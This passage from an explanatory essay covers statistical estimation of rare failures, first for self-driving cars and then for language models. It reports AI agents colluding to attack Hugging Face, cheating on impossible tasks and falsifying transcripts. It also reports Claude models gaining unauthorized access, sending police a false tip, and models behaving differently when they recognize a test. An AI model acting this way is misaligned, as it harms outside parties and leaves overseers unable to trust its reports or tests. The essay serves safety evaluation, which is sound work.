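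*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) tries to guard against errors of this kind by estimating upper and lower bounds on the failure probability instead of a single value. A neural network learns the set of simulated scenarios that lead to failure. The method then searches for dominating points, roughly the most probable failures in each part of that set, and samples around them. If the learned set is somewhat too large, the upper bound is too high, which is a safer error than leaving out a group of failures. But the bound holds only if the set contains all the failures. A tester can guarantee this only by assuming something about the shape of the set, because no sample of scenarios can rule out another group of failures elsewhere.

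An unbiased estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only as far as they can estimate how real drivers behave. Feng, Sun and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving scenarios in six layers, but their simulations mainly vary two of them, the road's geometry and the moving vehicles. The layers they leave out include weather, road rules and temporary changes such as a construction closure.

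### From near misses to crashes

Traffic engineers were using extreme value theory before self-driving cars were common. Crashes at any one intersection are too rare to count in a reasonable time, but near misses happen every day. Engineers often measure near misses by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A value of zero means a collision, so they can estimate crash risk without any crash data by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the closest encounters and extending it to zero.

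Suppose that cameras record 100 encounters a month with a gap of less than one second, and that the fitted scale σ is 0.1 seconds. The expected number of crashes per month is then

100 × (1 + 10ξ)^(−1/ξ),

or 100 × e^(−10) when ξ is 0.

| Shape parameter ξ | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | no crashes possible |
| −0.05 | 870 years |
| 0 | 18 years |
| 0.05 | 2.8 years |

Two years of recording would provide 2,400 such encounters, but the standard error of ξ would still be about 0.02. The forecast could easily be several times too high or too low.

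Even so, the method has had some success. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* describes how researchers at Purdue University filmed eight hours of traffic at each of several intersections to estimate how often cars collide at right angles. In an evaluation at twelve intersections, the forecasts for seven were consistent with the recorded number of crashes. This is a modest result, because crash counts at a single intersection are so small that a wide range of forecasts would be consistent with them. Other studies have applied the theory to lane changes on freeways and to head-on collisions during passing.

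For automated driving, the best evidence comes from a study of rear-end collisions. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used 250,000 kilometers of field data to forecast how often cars would collide. Their forecasts were reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics. They see this as a sign that the method can predict collisions from data that contain none.

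The choice of near-miss measure matters a lot, however. Suppose one driver is 2 meters behind the car ahead and closing at 2 meters per second, while another is 20 meters behind and closing at 20 meters per second. Both have a time to collision of one second. The first driver can avoid a crash by braking gently, at 1 meter per second squared. The second needs to brake ten times as hard, which is more than most cars can manage. A distribution fitted to times to collision treats both situations as equally close to a crash.

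An earlier study by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found that a measure based on the point at which a collision becomes inevitable was more robust than one based on the collision itself. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017), they also found that the measure used significantly affects the conclusions. A more recent study of Volvo field data, *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), uses the brake threat number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking it has available. This measure would clearly separate the two cars in the example.

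Splitting is also sensitive to the choice of threat measure. When researchers used subset simulation to search for collisions in simulated scenarios, the precision of the estimated failure rate differed significantly between threat measures. The choice can also affect importance sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the center of the tested car, so a sideswipe got a more extreme value than a head-on or rear-end crash. The most dangerous events by this measure included many sideswipes only because of where the reference point was.

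A forecast for one system may also be inaccurate for another. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* used near misses in data from the United States and Singapore to forecast 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometers driven by autonomous vehicles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have hit between 1,000 and 1,600 pedestrians by June 2026. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast was for other vehicles and locations and includes collisions that injure nobody, but those differences would have to account for a more than 100-fold gap.

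Near misses may be more useful for noticing that a system has become dangerous than for predicting its exact crash rate. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung proposes monitoring near misses in cars already on the road. In a fictional case where a manufacturer released an unsafe function, this monitoring greatly reduced the public's exposure to risk compared with waiting to count actual events.

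### When a crash has no near miss

Forecasting crashes from near misses assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is plausible for many rear-end collisions, where a car follows too closely or brakes a little late and small differences in timing determine whether it stops in time. The near misses and crashes then have the same causes and belong to the same tail of the distribution.

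The assumption fails if a car's sensors don't detect a stopped truck, because the car then doesn't brake at all, rather than braking late. Nearly all recorded near misses come from encounters in which the sensors worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the sensors fail. Schwarzer and Niekum had the same problem because their test sets lacked strong attacks. A forecast can also predict an event that may lead to a crash rather than the crash itself. For example, researchers have used the time until a car crosses the edge of the road to estimate how often cars run off it, but only some of those cars hit anything.

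A near-miss measure might not detect the kinds of failures Waymo's cars recently had on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Fortune, November 2026).

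A car that drives smoothly into an empty closed lane, with no other vehicle nearby, has a very long time to collision and needs no hard braking. Both measures therefore count its driving as safe, even though it has failed to recognize that the lane is closed. Neither would indicate danger until a worker or machine appeared in front of the car, and by then a crash might be hard to avoid. More miles of the same data would not help much, because the measures track how close the car is to objects, while the danger comes from being in the wrong place.

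Engineers could define a new score, such as the distance to the nearest traffic cone or the driving system's estimated probability that a lane is closed. The distance score would catch the mistake only if the cones stood where the engineers expected them, and the probability score only if the system assigned some probability to a closure. To define either score, the engineers would also have to think of construction closures in advance.

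The ban is consistent with Waymo's good safety record because that record excludes freeways. Even if it included them, a count of injuries would not show a failure that has not yet hurt anyone. The regulator acted on a judgment about what could happen, which it would not have gotten from the crash record or an ordinary near-miss forecast.

### What carries over to language models

The estimators used in driving apply to language models with little change. Researchers have used the cross-entropy method, subset simulation and the generalized Pareto distribution on both cars and language models. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because their importance weights are exact. In driving, the weights depend on a model of how other drivers behave, which may be wrong.

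Driving has a physical simulator, but no comparable simulator exists for chatbot users. The laws of motion limit what can happen on the road in the next second, and traffic recordings show how often drivers cut in or brake hard. Chatbot users can type anything, and they change their requests in response to the answers. Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, provides realistic openings but can't show how a user would have replied to a new model's answer.

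Crashes are also easier to recognize than harmful answers, which a judge would have to identify. US regulators require robotaxi operators to report crashes, and Waymo publishes its data so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. No language model has a comparable public record of real failures that researchers could use to check their forecasts.

The largest difference between driving and language models is that distance to a collision can be measured physically, while harmful answers have no built-in score for how close they are to occurring. Many language model failures resemble the construction closure more than the rear-end collision, because the system misunderstands its situation and its behavior looks normal until the harm is done.

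## Which assumptions hold for a deployed system?

An estimate made before release describes a deployed system only if testing and use are alike in the ways that affect failures. Extrapolation, importance sampling and splitting all assume that the inputs, the model's behavior and the surrounding software stay the same. They also all rely on the judge's definition of a failure, and some calculations require failures to be independent. After release, developers can check an estimate only if they notice the failures. The evidence is fairly reassuring about ordinary users and common failures, but much less so about attackers, AI agents and monitoring.

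### Ordinary users and attackers

To estimate risk across a population of queries, a tester needs test queries from the same population as deployment queries. An importance sampling estimate for one fixed query avoids this requirement, but the tester still has to choose which queries to measure and estimate how common each one is. Rewording a query can change its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude.

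For ordinary users, the best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 answer conversations recorded with the earlier model GPT-5.2 and others recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. If the difference between the two sets of conversations had been the only source of error, the largest error in 20 categories of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on the older conversations in WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic.

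These misbehaviors were common enough to count, so the results provide little evidence about the far tail. Williams and colleagues also warn that the results don't demonstrate robustness to a sudden change in a model's capabilities. People may use a more capable model for tasks they never tried with its predecessor.

Attackers are harder to represent because they look for inputs that the developer missed. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated this in their password game by taking the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 5,200 instead of about 57. Training the model on the same mismatch reduced the error 59-fold, but this required samples of the stronger attacks, which a developer can't get for attacks that nobody has invented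 yet.

Attackers can also change how common a known input is. If a system receives 2.5 billion queries a day, a prompt that makes up one in a billion of them appears two or three times a day. If someone posts that prompt on a forum and 25,000 people try it the next day, it makes up one in 100,000 queries, an increase of about 10,000-fold with no change to the model.

### Nearly identical distributions

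A developer who compares test scores with a sample of deployment scores before relying on a forecast could still miss a large difference in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove (Proposition 5) that two distributions can be almost identical overall, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and by the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

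The proof constructs an example. Let the test scores have the survival function e^(−x), so that the score one query in N exceeds is ln N. The deployment scores have the same distribution, except that a share 2/N of them come from a copy shifted upward by ln N + D. At least two deployment queries in N then score above ln N + D on average, so the one-in-N scores of the two distributions are at least D apart. Yet

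divergence ≤ (3/N) ln(1 + 2e^D), and distance ≤ 2(ln N + D)/N.

Both limits shrink toward zero as N grows, however large D is.

If N is one billion and D is 3, the divergence is at most about 0.00000001 and the distance at most about 0.00000005. A gap of 3 in elicitation scores is the difference between a probability of 1% and one of about 80%. A sample of a million deployment queries has a 0.2% chance of including one from the shifted group, but a deployment of a billion queries has an 86% chance.

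The proposition implies that a small overall difference between test and deployment queries is no evidence that their tails match. It doesn't show that every forecast fails at a given deployment size, and Schwarzer and Niekum note that a sufficiently cautious forecast could still be safe.

A limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment would be more useful. If deployment queries exceed each high score at most ρ times as often as test queries do, the developer can account for this by forecasting for ρN queries instead of N. In the example ρ is about 41, so a forecast for 41 billion queries would account for the difference, but not for the forecast's usual errors. Samples can't establish ρ for scores higher than any they contain, so the developer would need some other reason to believe the limit holds there, such as restrictions on who can use the system.

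### Failures with a common cause

The expected number of failures is np whether or not failures are independent, and the chance of at least one failure is at most np. However, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, the rule of three, and the formula F^n for a maximum all assume independence.

If a system is used a million times with a failure rate of one in a million, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If a shared fault instead makes uses fail 1,000 at a time, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure drops to about 0.1%.

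Common causes of failure also weaken the evidence from tests. If test runs pass or fail together in groups of 1,000, three million runs without a failure provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 1,000.

AI agents can become statistically dependent by communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

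Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat, because the test had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They also influenced each other once they were in contact. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced to a single coordinating agent.

If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points, but it assumes 30,000 independent observations, and these agents were closer to one observation of a large group. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, so testing them one at a time might have revealed no attack.

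It is safer to test agents in groups of the size used in deployment and treat each group as one observation. This greatly reduces the sample size. If no attack occurs in 30 groups of 1,000 agents, we can conclude only that the attack rate is at most about 10% per group.

### False alarms and missed failures

No judge is perfect, and for rare failures even a low rate of false alarms can dominate the result. If the true failure rate is p,

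measured rate = p × (share of failures caught) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate).

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 harmless answers. The measured rate is then 0.000001 + 0.0001, or 0.000101, which is about 100 times the true rate. Among a billion answers, the judge flags 1,000 real failures and about 100,000 harmless answers.

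The tester could in principle subtract the false-alarm rate, but a 1% relative error in that rate would be as large as the true failure rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, which requires about 100 million answers known to be harmless.

Having people check a sample of the flagged answers takes much less work. If they find 10 real failures among 1,000 flags, about 1% of flags are real. Multiplying the flag rate of 0.000101 by 1% gives a corrected failure rate of about one in a million, with a relative error of about 32%. The reviewers have to be very accurate, though, because mistaking 1% of the harmless answers for failures would double the estimate.

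Checking the outputs a judge flags doesn't reveal the failures it missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the estimate will be half as large as it should be. To measure the share it catches, a tester needs a collection of real failures, which is hard to get when failures are rare.

None of the three families of methods corrects the judge's mistakes. Importance sampling restores false alarms to their original frequency, as it does real failures. Splitting favors any answer the judge scores highly, including harmless ones. In the Gumbel-tail method, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 on every query keeps every elicitation score at or above −2.22. This floor hides differences between the safest queries but hardly affects queries with elicitation probabilities above 1%.

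Even an accurate judge needs a definition of failure. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. The definition can greatly change the result. For example, METR estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours long if it counted as success (eWeek, 2026).

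Comparing a forecast with results from real use doesn't reveal a grader's errors if the same grader scored the results and the data behind the forecast. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. This makes the two rates comparable, but if the graders made a mistake equally often in both periods, the forecast would still look accurate.

### Models that recognize a test

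A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs that GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked separate copies of the model whether a record came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for discussion of how it was being monitored or graded.

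| Sign of recognition | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the record a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning states that this is a test | 1.2% to 26.8% (tests of alignment only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers monitoring or grading | 0.8% to 76% | 0.12% |

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, though not necessarily. Anthropic reported a "moderate effect" for Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to Upstox. In the system card (a safety document) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior to be representative.

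A large test can be much less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and never fails those, its measured failure rate is 1% of its true rate. A million tests without a failure then provide as much evidence as 10,000 tests that the model doesn't recognize, and the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from three in a million to three in 10,000.

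More testing can't solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient program can find by testing the model's answers.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Harmful behavior that seems acceptable in a simulation could therefore occur in real use.

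More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three signs of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they use tools that can change files or send messages. In a test on OpenAI's internal coding work, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

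### Updates, tools and longer tasks

A forecast applies to one version of a model together with its instructions, tools and supporting software, and even a small mismatch between the tested and deployed systems can make it inaccurate. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in deployment was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test and deployed software, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

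Rates of misbehavior also changed after release. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes were between releases. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of the variation.

The rates of many common misbehaviors were nevertheless fairly stable. Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's was about as accurate overall as running the simulation, but the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Evidence from an earlier version is therefore useful, but least reliable for the behaviors that an update has changed.

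New tools introduce failures that a simulation may leave out. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents with imitations of any tool that stores or changes information. The test is safe and fast, but it doesn't cover delays, side effects or information that persists between requests. An agent could pass and still issue a refund twice in deployment because the first request was slow.

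Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a task of ten steps fails about once in 100,000 attempts and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 1,000. A rate per step transfers to longer tasks better than a rate per task if the risk per step stays constant. That risk may change, because an agent that has run out of legitimate options may start to look for ways to cheat, as many did in the ExploitGym test.

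A developer can deal with these changes by repeating the forecast after each significant update and giving each forecast an expiry date. The four GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied covered August 2025 to March 2026, so each forecast would have been current for only about two months.

### Failures that nobody notices

Real use can confirm a forecast only if someone notices the failures. Let d be the share of failures that monitoring catches. If n uses produce no reported failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(nd), compared with 3/n if monitoring catches every failure. If d is 10%, ten million uses without a reported failure give the same bound as one million uses with complete monitoring.

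Developers have sometimes overlooked failures in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or got around a restriction on real websites. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

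A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives (Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026)). This limited the harm but also made the police less likely to notice and complain. Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)), 81 days after the tip. The police put the delay at two months and called it "unacceptable."

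Searching old records can also miss failures. When Anthropic looked for hacking incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, it overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, so it didn't discover a January 2026 incident until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

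That result is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them again is weak evidence of how well the search would detect other kinds of failure.

Records can be unreliable too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening. METR later found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers may have fewer records to check when customers use a system. The rates Williams and colleagues measured after release exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API.

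To estimate d, a developer can plant known failures in the records and count how many the monitoring catches, or compare two separate monitors. Suppose one monitor finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and six are the same. The second monitor caught 30% of the failures that the first one found, so its 15 failures are probably about 30% of the total. That makes the total about 50, although the two monitors found only 29 between them. The calculation assumes that the monitors miss failures independently. If both miss the same kind of failure, the estimated total will be too low.

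### What a release decision needs

Anyone using an estimate such as "one failure in ten million" to decide whether to release a model needs to know its unit of exposure, which could be an answer, a conversation or an hour of an agent's work. They also need to know which users, model version and tools the estimate covers.

The estimated failure rate also needs an interval. At 2.5 billion queries a day, one failure in ten million answers means 250 failures a day. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 2,500. A developer who would accept 25 failures a day but not 2,500 needs better evidence or a smaller release.

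A developer can find a realistic interval by testing the method at a smaller scale. With 100,000 scored queries, the developer can use random sets of 1,000 to forecast the highest score among the rest, then measure the errors. These give a rough idea of the errors to expect when extrapolating from 100,000 queries to ten million, which is also a factor of 100. The errors at that scale could still be larger, because the tail may change shape or contain kinds of query that are absent from the 100,000.

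Heavy use after release makes the forecast easy to check. If the forecast is 250 independent failures a day, the daily count will usually vary by about 16, so 400 failures in one day would show that the forecast was too low. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would also flag about 250,000 harmless answers a day. And checking after release is too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

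The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are close to what a release decision needs. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results in deployment, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across three releases, their 60 forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. They recommend publishing such predictions in system cards. But their method only counts failures in simulated conversations, and they set the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about three in 100,000. For rarer failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, much as in importance sampling.

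Other documents report observed rates or give a judgment in words. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview says that monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. A billion outputs could still include up to 2,000 such cases. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 concludes, without stating a probability, that the model does not pose "a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe.

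Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, but their estimates can be qualitative. The FAA's guidance for aircraft, by contrast, sets a numerical target.
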